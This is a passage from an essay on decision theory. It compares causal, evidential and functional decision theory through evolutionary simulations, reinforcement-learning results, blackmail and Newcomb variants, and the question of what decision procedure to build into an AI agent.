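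*Can you control the past?* describes two identical computer programs in separate rooms that receive the same inputs. Each wants money only for itself, and must either send the other $1 million or take $1,000. The essay holds that both should send the million, since they are bound to do the same thing, and that uncertainty about "who are you" wouldn't lead CDT to recommend this. Whichever program it is, taking the $1,000 causes it to have $1,000 more. CDT would recommend sending the million if their motives were different, so that both wanted the program in the left-hand room to be rich, and neither knew which room it was in. Sending would then be worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking the $1,000, the same figure as in Newcomb's problem. But a selfish program in the right-hand room has no reason to want the left-hand program to be rich.

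## Would evolution or learning favour agents who follow the best policy?

Carl leaves the $1,000 only if he thinks he may be a simulation. Evolution could produce agents who leave it without thinking this. Suppose that agents inherit their response to a full box, and that richer agents have more offspring. An agent's wealth depends both on how often she finds box B full and on what she does when it is, so selection favours agents with a higher average payoff across all the situations they meet. If those situations come up as often as the prior implies, an agent's average payoff approaches the ex ante expected utility of her policy. Selection should therefore spread policy-optimal dispositions, which are those that belong to the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility.

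### Two types in one population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) tests this in a computer simulation. It starts with 3,000 agents, half of whom follow FDT and half CDT. In each generation, every agent plays transparent Newcomb 100 times, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. The program then copies 1 per cent of the agents and removes 1 per cent. High earners are more likely to be copied, and low earners are more likely to be removed. The program also reassigns 0.1 per cent of agents to a random type, to imitate mutation.

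An FDT agent leaves the smaller prize when she sees both boxes full, and earns 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round on average. A CDT agent takes both boxes and earns 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. At the start, FDT agents should therefore account for about 90 per cent of the births and 10 per cent of the deaths, and they soon take over. Topper reports that they take over even if everyone follows CDT at first, because mutation produces the first few FDT agents.

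Topper also ran the simulation six times with random prizes and random levels of accuracy above 50 per cent. FDT took over in three of them. When the predictor is poor or the prizes are close in size, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, so neither type has an advantage. If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, for example, leaving the smaller prize is the better policy only if the larger prize is more than three times as big.

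Topper would rather settle the dispute empirically than by philosophical argument, but this experiment could hardly have come out differently, because the payoff formulas determine which type earns more and the program copies whoever earns more.

The simulation also doesn't select for FDT's reasoning. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which models how selection shapes AI agents, points out that selection acts only on what an agent does, whatever objectives it was built with. Followers of updateless EDT would spread through Topper's population just as fast as agents like Fiona, and so would agents who left the smaller prize because they thought small prizes were unlucky.

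### Learning one act at a time

Agents can also acquire dispositions by trial and error during their own lives, with possibly the opposite result. Suppose a computer program plays transparent Newcomb repeatedly, with the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000. It records the average payoff that has followed each act, separately for when it sees box B full and when it sees it empty. It usually chooses the act with the higher average, but occasionally tries the other. The predictor knows how likely the program currently is to leave the $1,000 when it sees that box B is full, and forecasts its choice with 99 per cent accuracy. When box B is empty, the program takes both boxes.

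| Chance that the program leaves the $1,000 | Chance that box B is full | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | $990,010 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,750 |
| 10% | 10.8% | $108,989 |
| 0% | 1% | $11,000 |

In every row, when the program sees a full box, it gets $1,000,000 if it leaves the $1,000 and $1,001,000 if it takes both. The program therefore learns to take both, and moves down the table. It gains $1,000 on each full box but sees fewer and fewer of them. Because it keeps a separate average for each observation, its records don't connect the empty boxes with what it does on full ones.

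A program that tried one policy for 1,000 rounds and another for the next 1,000, then compared the totals, would move up the table instead. Topper's simulation resembles this program because it copies whole agents according to their total earnings in a generation. So evolution could give a creature a tendency to leave the $1,000 that it could then unlearn from experience.

### What reinforcement learners can settle on

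Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), prove a general result about programs that score acts separately in environments where rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its acts. Their practical example is a self-driving car. If a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, careful driving will probably score better, since fewer accidents make up for slower journeys. But if a whole fleet drives carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of its cars, and journeys will take much longer than the experiment suggested.

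These programs keep an estimate of the future reward from each act in each situation. Bell and colleagues assume that a program tries every act infinitely often, that it comes to choose the act with the highest estimate almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. They prove that such a program can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one that always selects the best act available *given that the program has that policy*. The term comes from a doctrine in decision theory that a choice is rational only if the agent would still favour it after learning that she had made it.

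In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability *p* that the program takes one box. A policy is then worth 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is always to take one box. But whatever *p* is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Always taking both is therefore the only ratifiable policy, so the program can't settle on the best one.

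The table compares the best policy with the ratifiable ones in four of their problems. In the coordination game, the program plays against an opponent who follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. In this version of Death in Damascus, escaping Death is worth 10, and meeting him is worth 5 in Aleppo and nothing in Damascus. The last problem is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the program does. A win is worth 1 and a loss −10.

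| Problem | Best policy | Value | Ratifiable policies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take one box | 10 | Always take both | 5 |
| Coordination game | Always *a* | 2 | Always *a*; always *b*; *a* one time in three | 2; 1; 0.67 |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo two times in three | 6.67 | The same | 6.67 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Always the same move | 0 | Each move one time in three | −3 |

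Learning act by act finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. In experiments, a program chose between the cities at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated value. It reliably reached the best policy if it reduced the randomness slowly enough. But in the coordination game, a program may settle on *b*, because switching to *a* earns nothing while the opponent keeps choosing *b*.

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock draws every game, which is the best it can do. But its records show that paper would have beaten rock, so it switches to paper, and its opponent does the same. Bell and colleagues suspect that such programs never settle on a strategy in this game. In their experiments, one type of program kept changing its favourite move, staying with each new favourite longer than the last.

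A program can stay with one-boxing, the best policy, only if it never discovers that taking both boxes pays 5 more. This may happen if it stops experimenting too early.

These results depend on the predictor knowing the program's probabilities but not which act they will produce on a given occasion. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the act itself, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. With an opaque box and the usual prizes, one-boxing would then be followed by $990,000 on average and two-boxing by $11,000, so a program would learn to take one box. Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that an agent who repeats the acts that were followed by high rewards in similar problems ends up doing what EDT recommends. This kind of learning doesn't favour the best policy when the boxes are transparent, because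 EDT then recommends taking both.

Later research has mostly looked for stable policies rather than the best ones. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study a program that repeatedly optimises its policy for an environment that changes in response. Under certain assumptions, this process leads to a "performatively stable" policy, which is roughly one that is best for the environment it produces. Carl's policy is stable in this sense, because taking both boxes is best when predictors expect it. Fiona's isn't, because her policy leads to full boxes, and taking both would then earn her $1,000 more each time.

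The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* scores whole policies instead. With prizes of $10 and $1, it follows the best policy by taking one box whenever the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate. But its designers give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. Bell and colleagues suggest training a program to predict the reward from a whole policy, but leave open how practical this would be.

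### Recognising types

Topper's predictor detects what each agent would do, but in other evolutionary models the predictors detect the agent's type. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, randomly match predictors with choosers from a separate population. Choosers who take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility take one box, and those who ignore it take both. The predictors can see which type a chooser is, and evolution favours the one-boxers. Albert and Heiner also prove that this result requires no unusual assumptions about causation. A causal decision theorist can accept it, since a chooser's type causes both the prediction and her choice.

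The model assumes that a chooser can't look like one type and act like the other. Suppose instead that predictors rely on a visible trait that one-boxers happen to have, such as an honest face. A two-boxer born with the same face would find the box full and take both prizes. She would earn slightly more than the one-boxers, so her descendants would slowly replace them, at least until predictors stopped relying on that trait.

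Imitators would do far more damage in another of Topper's simulations, where pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent sees a signal of the other's type that is right 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates the other agent follows FDT, and otherwise defect. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and unconditional cooperators. FDT agents earn 6.8 on average in the first generation, against 6.1 for CDT agents, and eventually take over.

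Topper doesn't include an agent who sends the FDT signal but always defects. Once FDT agents have taken over, they earn an average of 6.7 from playing one another. They would cooperate with an impostor 90 per cent of the time, so she would earn an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Selection would therefore favour the impostor over the FDT agents.

Even without impostors, how well FDT agents spread depends on how reliably agents can recognise one another. When the signal is right only 60 per cent of the time, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than CDT agents. Topper argues that people are partly transparent, since otherwise poker players would gain nothing from studying one another's faces. But poker players also practise hiding what they think. Evolution would favour that skill too, so how transparent people end up being remains an open question.

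### When everyone shares the same coin

Even if predictors can't be fooled, selection may not favour the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility. Suppose a population plays a version of counterfactual mugging once a generation, with payoffs in offspring. Payers average 1.9 offspring if the coin lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails. Refusers always have one. Before the toss, a payer expects 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.2 offspring, so paying looks like the better policy.

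If Omega tosses a separate coin for each agent, about half the payers win in every generation, and the number of payers grows by 20 per cent each time. But if Omega tosses one coin for everybody, all the payers win or lose together. One generation of heads and one of tails, in either order, multiply their number by 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so over the long run it shrinks by about 2.5 per cent a generation. The table starts with 1,000 agents of each type and assumes that the shared coin lands heads exactly half the time.

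| Type | After 20 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Payers with separate coins | about 38,000 | about 9.1 million |
| Payers with one shared coin | about 600 | about 280 |
| Refusers | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Before the first toss, the expected number of payers is the same with a shared coin as with separate ones. But with a shared coin, that number is high only because of a few possible histories with unusually many heads. In nearly every history that lasts long enough, the refusers outnumber the payers.

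Robson's *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996) gives the general theory. When each individual's risk is independent, selection favours the type with the highest expected number of offspring. When a risk affects everybody at once, a type's long-run growth depends on the average *logarithm* of its number of offspring, which gives bad generations more weight. Robson shows that evolved preferences may therefore violate expected utility theory, and may even lead someone to choose a gamble that gives her worse odds. For example, suppose that members of one type each toss their own fair coin, and have 1.8 offspring on heads and 0.45 on tails. Members of another type all share one toss, and have 1.9 offspring on heads and 0.5 on tails. The first type grows by 12.5 per cent a generation and will outgrow the second, although each of its members would have had more offspring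 with the second type's gamble, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

A defender of the evolutionary argument might try to include this in the payoffs by counting the logarithm of offspring as utility. That would give the right answer for the shared coin but the wrong one for separate coins, where refusers would seem to do better than payers. No measure based only on an agent's own offspring works for both cases.

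Shared risk doesn't always favour a different policy, though. In transparent Newcomb, suppose that the predictor errs about all agents of a type at once and that offspring are proportional to money. If we average logarithms, Fiona's policy is equivalent to a steady payoff of about $933,000 and Carl's to about $1,072, so hers still does far better. The policy of paying Omega is more vulnerable to shared risk, because payers have fewer offspring than refusers in half of all generations.

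Economists disagree about how much shared risk mattered in human evolution. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report a model by Robatto and Szentes in which shared and separate risks lead to the same long-run growth. The model assumes that time is continuous and that age doesn't affect birth or death rates. When either rate depends on age, as it does in humans, the two kinds of risk generally lead to different growth, although shared risk doesn't always lead to slower growth.

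Robson and Robalino also describe an experiment by Oprea and Robalino in which people stacked boxes before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for each box if the laser missed their stack and nothing if it hit. They took slightly less risk when the same laser also determined what 30 other people earned. This suggests that people dislike shared risk, as Robson's theory predicts, but an experiment with small sums of money can't show why they came to dislike it.

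### Evolving pride instead of a decision theory

Schwarz accepts that situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma probably came up often in our evolutionary history, but doubts that evolution had to change how we make decisions. It could have changed what we care about instead. Suppose Donald is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than give in. Refusing to pay is then his best act by CDT's standard, even after the demand arrives. A blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone, as she would Fiona.

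Concern for other people can have the same effect in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In Schwarz's version, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish twin who follows CDT confesses. But suppose a twin minds the other's years in prison as much as her own. If the other stays silent, the pair serve two years in total if she does too, and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, they serve ten in total either way. By her standard, staying silent is never worse than confessing and may be much better.

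Schwarz recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for similar but fuller accounts. The economist Robert Frank argued similarly in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt and anger can benefit people by committing them to acts that are not in their narrow self-interest, as long as others can tell they have these emotions.

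Robson and Robalino give a reason to expect evolution to work through preferences. They compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The individual knows more about local conditions, but she has too few children to learn from experience which choices lead to more of them. Suppose one option produces two children with probability 2/3 and one child otherwise, while another has these probabilities reversed. If she tries each once and sticks with whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, she will choose the worse option a third of the time. She will always choose the better option if she inherits a preference for it.

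An inherited preference could also correct the program that learned to take both boxes. If taking the extra $1,000 made it feel guilt equivalent to losing $2,000, it would record a higher average for leaving the $1,000 when the box was full. It could keep comparing one act at a time and still get a full box nearly every time.

Pride and FDT sometimes lead to different behaviour. Suppose a blackmailer sends demands to everybody without trying to predict who will pay. Fiona pays, because refusing wouldn't have made a demand any less likely. Someone proud enough refuses, because she hates giving in. So when people refuse to pay even a blackmailer who clearly chose them at random, pride is the better explanation. When they refuse only blackmailers who choose their victims carefully, they may be reasoning more like Fiona.

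Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. This is a good reply to the argument that evolution must have made us functional decision theorists. But it doesn't settle what an agent who cares only about money should do in front of a full box, because pride and guilt remove the conflict only for people who feel them.

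### Does selection make a disposition rational?

Topper hopes that evolutionary simulations will help dissolve the question of what it means to be rational. The simulation of transparent Newcomb can't do this, because it starts counting each agent's earnings before the prediction is made. If every round started with both boxes already full, CDT would spread instead.

Carl can't appeal to learning either. A program that compares how its acts turn out when the box is full learns to take both boxes, because its records start after it has seen that the box is full. Bell and colleagues say the behaviour of such programs isn't always desirable, and they hope their results will help designers correct it.

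Fiona might answer that the starting point isn't arbitrary in evolution. Real creatures do live through the whole sequence, from being predicted to being paid, and their descendants inherit whatever worked. This is a good reason to expect creatures whose behaviour other animals can predict to keep some commitments even when breaking them would be better for them. But to conclude that keeping them is rational, Fiona would still need the principle that it is rational to act on a good disposition. She would also need a reason to care about how many descendants she has, since that is what evolution favours. The shared coin example shows how much this can differ from what she expects for herself.

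Selection may also explain why people have strong intuitions about these problems. Someone's feeling that the hitchhiker should pay may come from having ancestors who did well by keeping promises. Her feeling that one should take the $1,000 in plain view may come from almost never having faced a choice that someone had predicted. Both explanations would work whether or not the intuitions are correct, so neither side can use this kind of explanation to dismiss only the other's intuitions.

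Training can also change explicit opinions about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory after reinforcement learning in those dilemmas. This is evidence about the effects of the training, not about whether CDT is correct. Similarly, if a population of agents believes in FDT because their ancestors met good predictors, their belief isn't evidence about whether FDT is correct.

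## Can the choice of standpoint be settled without begging the question?

Selection and training can explain why someone favours a decision theory without showing that the theory is right. Carl and Fiona could instead try to agree on a measure of success and then see who scores higher. But each already has a measure, and so do followers of EDT.

### Three measures, three winners

XOR Blackmail, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein, helps to distinguish the measures. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this.

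Suppose she gets the letter. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure she has them and loses $1,000,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying does nothing about termites. A follower of FDT also refuses, because refusing is the policy with the lower expected loss. If the prior probability of termites is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 for a policy of paying and $100,000 for a policy of refusing.

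The table shows which choice scores highest on each measure, and which theory recommends those choices.

| Measure | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, full box | XOR Blackmail, after the letter | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the policy under the prior | Take one box | Leave the $1,000 | Refuse | FDT |
| Causal expected utility of the act after any observation | Take both | Take both | Refuse | CDT |
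| Average return given the act and any observation | Take one box | Take both | Pay | EDT |

Each theory comes first on its own measure, because if a theory's followers maximise some quantity, nobody with the same options and information can get more of it. (UDT is the theory that maximises the first measure by definition, but FDT agrees with it in these three problems.) A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also says that every theory is the best according to itself, and calls this "not very interesting".

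The mathematics of expected utility doesn't break the tie. All three theories tell an agent who has observed *x* to choose the act *a* that maximises

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability that *o* would come about if she did *a* after observing *x*. They disagree about what the arrow means. Joyce proved in 1999 that anyone whose preferences and judgments of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise a quantity of this form, but his theorem leaves the meaning of the arrow open. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that FDT can therefore rest on the theorem just as CDT does. They are right, but this also means that Carl and Fiona can both satisfy the axioms. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, describes the disagreement as one about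 which facts an agent should hold fixed while she compares her options.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests another approach, which is to score each theory on many problems, weight each problem, and add up the weighted scores. The problems can include rigged ones. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a being called Omicron lets the agent take $1,000, and gives her another $1,000,000 if a simulation of her takes both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. "Newcomb's Apology" gives her the million if the simulation takes one box.

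| Problem | Follower of FDT gets | Follower of CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the two rigged problems have equal weight, they cancel out, leaving only Newcomb's problem, in which FDT wins. Prizes for following a named theory cancel in the same way. This is a sensible way to handle rigged problems, but all the scores in the table are counted from before the prediction. If we add a problem that starts with the million already in plain view, CDT scores $1,000 more than FDT on it. No opposite problem can cancel this advantage, because an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring can't do better than a follower of CDT. The weights determine how much each problem counts but not when it starts. Greene faces the same choice when he decides whether an experiment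 should vary the act or the theory.

### Paying not to know

A more promising test is how a theory treats information. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is widely accepted in economics that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. Suppose an agent can choose, before the predictor examines her, whether box B will be transparent or opaque. If it's opaque, the predictor forecasts whether she will take only box B.

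| Follower of | Expected payoff if she can see inside | Expected payoff if she can't | Value of seeing inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | −$979,000 |
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| FDT | $990,010 | $990,000 | $10 |

A follower of EDT would pay up to $979,000 to keep box B opaque. Carl wouldn't pay anything, because he takes both boxes either way. Fiona would pay up to $10 to make B transparent, since she could then take the $1,000 on the rare occasions when B is empty.

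Information costs the follower of EDT so much only because of what she does with it. We can show that free information never lowers the value of the *best* policy, as long as the predictor goes on using the same rule:

1. Let *a* be the agent's best act if she can't look.
2. If she can look, one of her possible policies is to do *a* whatever she sees.
3. The predictor responds to that policy exactly as she would have responded to *a*, so the two have the same expected utility.
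4. The best policy with the information is at least as good as that one, so it is at least as good as *a* without the information.

In transparent Newcomb, *a* is taking only box B, which is worth $990,000. Taking only box B whatever Fiona sees is also worth $990,000, and her policy is worth $10 more. The third step would fail if the predictor left box B empty for anyone who looked inside. Even Fiona would then lose money by looking, but the information would no longer be free.

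The follower of EDT can't take advantage of this result, because she will take both boxes once she sees the million. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss Optional Newcomb, in which the predictor has already made her forecast and experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. A follower of EDT pays. They find this less troubling than their own case of the prisoner who pays for better news about whether he will be tortured. Paying the $1 stops her from later making a choice she now thinks is bad, and she would rather commit herself for free if she could, whereas the prisoner has no later choice to guard against. This is a good defence of paying the $1 if she knows she will follow EDT later, but it doesn't show that she should follow EDT later.

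Carl passes the test in transparent Newcomb but fails it in mechanical blackmail. If he gets the letter, he will pay $1,000, and the blackmailer knows this. Suppose he could buy a machine that shreds all his post before he reads it. He couldn't pay a demand he had never seen, so the blackmailer, a perfect predictor, wouldn't blackmail him. He should therefore be willing to pay up to $1,000 for the shredder before she makes her forecast. Fiona doesn't need one, since she can read her post and refuse to pay.

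Does this give Carl a reason to change his theory? The economists' commonplace is about agents whose choices don't affect what they will observe, and a predictor breaks that assumption. Carl can also explain that the shredder helps him by causing the blackmailer to leave him alone. Once she has started her program, he would much rather read the letter, because he can then lose $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A follower of EDT has a harder time explaining why she pays for ignorance in Optional Newcomb, because the money is already in the box or not, and her payment doesn't cause anyone to act differently.

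The argument from information is therefore a better objection to EDT than to CDT. It shows that someone who always follows the best policy never needs to avoid free information, but Carl doesn't claim to follow the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares base this argument on the argument from utility, so for them, too, it depends on a prior view about how to measure utility.

### Would a theory choose itself?

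We could also use each theory to evaluate which theory to follow. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised this possibility in 1982, and Meacham gives it a precise form. He uses an agent's decision rule, along with her beliefs and values at some time, to rank every comprehensive strategy, meaning every way of assigning acts to decision problems. The rule is "self-recommending" if the strategies its followers would carry out are among the highest ranked.

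Meacham doesn't expect a good rule to recommend itself in every case. Suppose an agent knows a coin has landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would rather follow a rule of always betting on heads than one that relies on what she will believe later. The problem is with her memory, not her decision theory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update on their evidence in the standard way, keep their values and almost certainly follow the rule.

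EDT still fails in transparent Newcomb, and CDT fails in Satan's Apple, where it ranks stopping after 100 pieces above the strategy its followers carry out. Both theories also fail in mechanical blackmail if an agent chooses her rule early enough. The table shows how each theory would advise the agent to respond to a letter if she could choose her response at two times.

| Theory giving the advice | Before the blackmailer's prediction | After the letter has arrived |
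|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Pay |
| EDT | Refuse | Pay |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a theory advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible, we can praise it for recognising its own flaws, but it is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Carl would deny that this advice shows a flaw in his theory. As with his advance regret, he thinks the advice should change when the effects of following it change.

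A bad theory can also easily recommend itself. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares's alphabetical theory always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Given a choice between the alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional theories, it picks itself, both before and after any prediction. So the fact that a theory recommends itself is no evidence that it is correct, although it might be evidence against a theory if it recommends a different one.

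An FDT agent's approval of FDT also depends on FDT's way of imagining alternatives. Suppose Fiona has received a mistaken letter and could follow CDT just long enough to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say she wouldn't want to, because "according to her hypotheticals", blackmailers would target her more often if FDT were an algorithm that found a way to pay after receiving a letter. But if she held the arrival of the letter fixed, as Carl would, she would conclude that switching would save her $999,000. Fiona and Carl can each approve of their own theory at this point, but each relies on that theory to do so.

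FDT's hypotheticals are also incomplete. Levinstein and Soares concede that a full statement of the theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, as well as an account of mathematically impossible outputs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the machine is computing the negative of each answer, but if it marks positive numbers, the machine is doing the same sums as ours. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which reading is correct. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether the blackmailer's model runs Fiona's algorithm, and so no fact about whether FDT tells her to refuse.

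A defender of FDT can reply that the two calculators are easy to translate into each other, and that Fiona only needs a reliable translation between the model's output and her own. This solves the problem of the minus signs. But people can also translate between symptoms and diseases, and FDT's followers are supposed to ignore a correlation of that kind, so its defenders still need to say which translations matter.

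FDT does not always recommend adopting FDT either. Anyone about to enter a world that punishes FDT's followers would have reason to adopt a different theory, even by FDT's standard. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. Carl and Fiona would have to agree on which problems are fair before they could use this stability as a neutral test.

### Separate verdicts on acts and policies

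MacAskill thinks we can have most of what FDT promises without giving up CDT. Moral philosophers assess characters, motives and sets of rules as well as acts, and he calls each of these an "evaluative focal point". Under what he calls global expected utility theory, the right option at every focal point is the one that maximises expected utility. Global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility causally.

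In a prisoner's dilemma, global CDT can imply both that defecting is the right act and that a person who cooperates is the right sort of person to be. The second holds if, for example, she will face many such dilemmas and other people can tell what she is like. MacAskill says the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He thinks "rational irrationality" is a misleading name for this, because the disposition is rational and the resulting act isn't, so no single thing is both rational and irrational.

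On this view, critics who judge the branch and defenders who judge the policy could both be right. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds that a rational algorithm can take an irrational action without contradiction, because "rational" describes two different things.

This explains much of the argument, but Fiona and Carl also disagree about policies in some cases. Global CDT ranks dispositions by what they cause, so, like updateless CDT, it differs from FDT when a predictor simulated the agent from her DNA before she was born. It also differs from FDT when the agent first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed tails. By then a disposition to pay can only cost her $100, so global CDT recommends against acquiring it. The two theories agree about policies only when the agent can adopt a policy before the prediction.

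A more serious objection is that an agent who has received the blackmail letter must either pay or refuse. She can't be reliably disposed to refuse and also pay, and when she asks what to do, it doesn't help to hear that one answer is about her policy and the other is about her act. Global CDT evaluates Fiona's policy favorably but recommends paying, as Carl does, so it isn't neutral between them.

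MacAskill also mentions an alternative modelled on rule-consequentialism, the moral theory that judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best rules. This alternative would judge an individual agent's policy by its expected utility and her act by whether it belongs to the best policy, so under it she should refuse. Both this theory and global CDT distinguish acts from policies, but they differ on which assessment should guide the act.

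Barnett explicitly gives that role to the policy. Barnett means "policy-based causal decision theory" to be an account of ideal rational choice for both humans and machines, and treats what to program into an AI as a separate question. Followers of the theory sometimes refuse to condition on what they have observed, and Barnett argues that this becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. Someone who holds this view can't accept the compromise that CDT is right about acts and policy-based theories are right only about what kind of agent to be.

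### Is it only about the word "rational"?

We can test whether people disagree only about a word by having them stop using it. Suppose Carl and Fiona agree to say "policy-optimal" for the act that belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, and "best from here" for the act with the highest causal expected utility after the observation. They agree about all the probabilities and payoffs, and they agree that leaving the $1,000 is policy-optimal and that taking it is best from here. Fiona still leaves the money and Carl still takes it, so they disagree about what to do.

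In other cases the disagreement is verbal. Someone who has made Schmied's commitment and someone who follows FDT may both take Left in Bomb, though only one of them calls it rational. If they would also act alike in every other problem, they have no practical disagreement.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses, and Carl could accept that as a definition. But they also hold that somebody who gets a mechanical blackmail letter should refuse to pay "in real life", and Carl rejects that advice whatever words they use.

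Talking about outcomes instead of rationality leaves the same problem. When one commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests doing so, another asks whether we should compare the outcomes of a single decision or those of generally following an algorithm. Which theory does better still depends on which of these the speaker means, as it did with "rational".

Suppose the blackmailer is accurate enough that refusing is the better policy, and that a designer starts work on an agent before the blackmailer makes her forecast. The table shows what follows for the designer and for someone who already has the letter.

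| View of the dispute | Someone designing an agent | Someone holding the letter |
|---|---|---|
| It is only about the word "rational" | Build one that refuses | Defining the word won't tell her what to do |
| It is about what to do, and the act that is best from here is right | Build one that refuses | Pay $1,000 |
| It is about what to do, and the policy-optimal act is right | Build one that refuses | Refuse and lose $1,000,000 |

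The designer can choose a decision procedure without settling the philosophical question, but needs to know a lot about the world, including how many blackmailers make predictions and how often they are wrong. MacAskill expects the best procedure to code into an AI to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the agent's computing resources. A designer can also ignore problems that the agent will never face, and so could disregard Bomb. Barnett notes that this reply is legitimate when we are deciding what to program into an AI, but not when we are looking for an ideal theory of rationality. Philosophers who defend FDT as such a theory therefore still have to address Bomb.

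Designers would disagree about which agent to build if the blackmailer had made her forecast before they started work. A designer who reasons like Carl would build an agent that pays, because he can no longer influence her. A designer who reasons like Fiona would still build an agent that refuses, provided the blackmailer had modelled the designer's reasoning.

They could also disagree after building identical agents that refuse. Suppose a designer can still message the agent privately and learns that it has just received a mistaken letter. Telling it to pay would save $999,000. But if designers would send such messages, a good blackmailer would foresee that too and target their agents more often. The designer therefore faces the same choice as the person holding the letter, and would send the message if they reason like Carl but not if they reason like Fiona.
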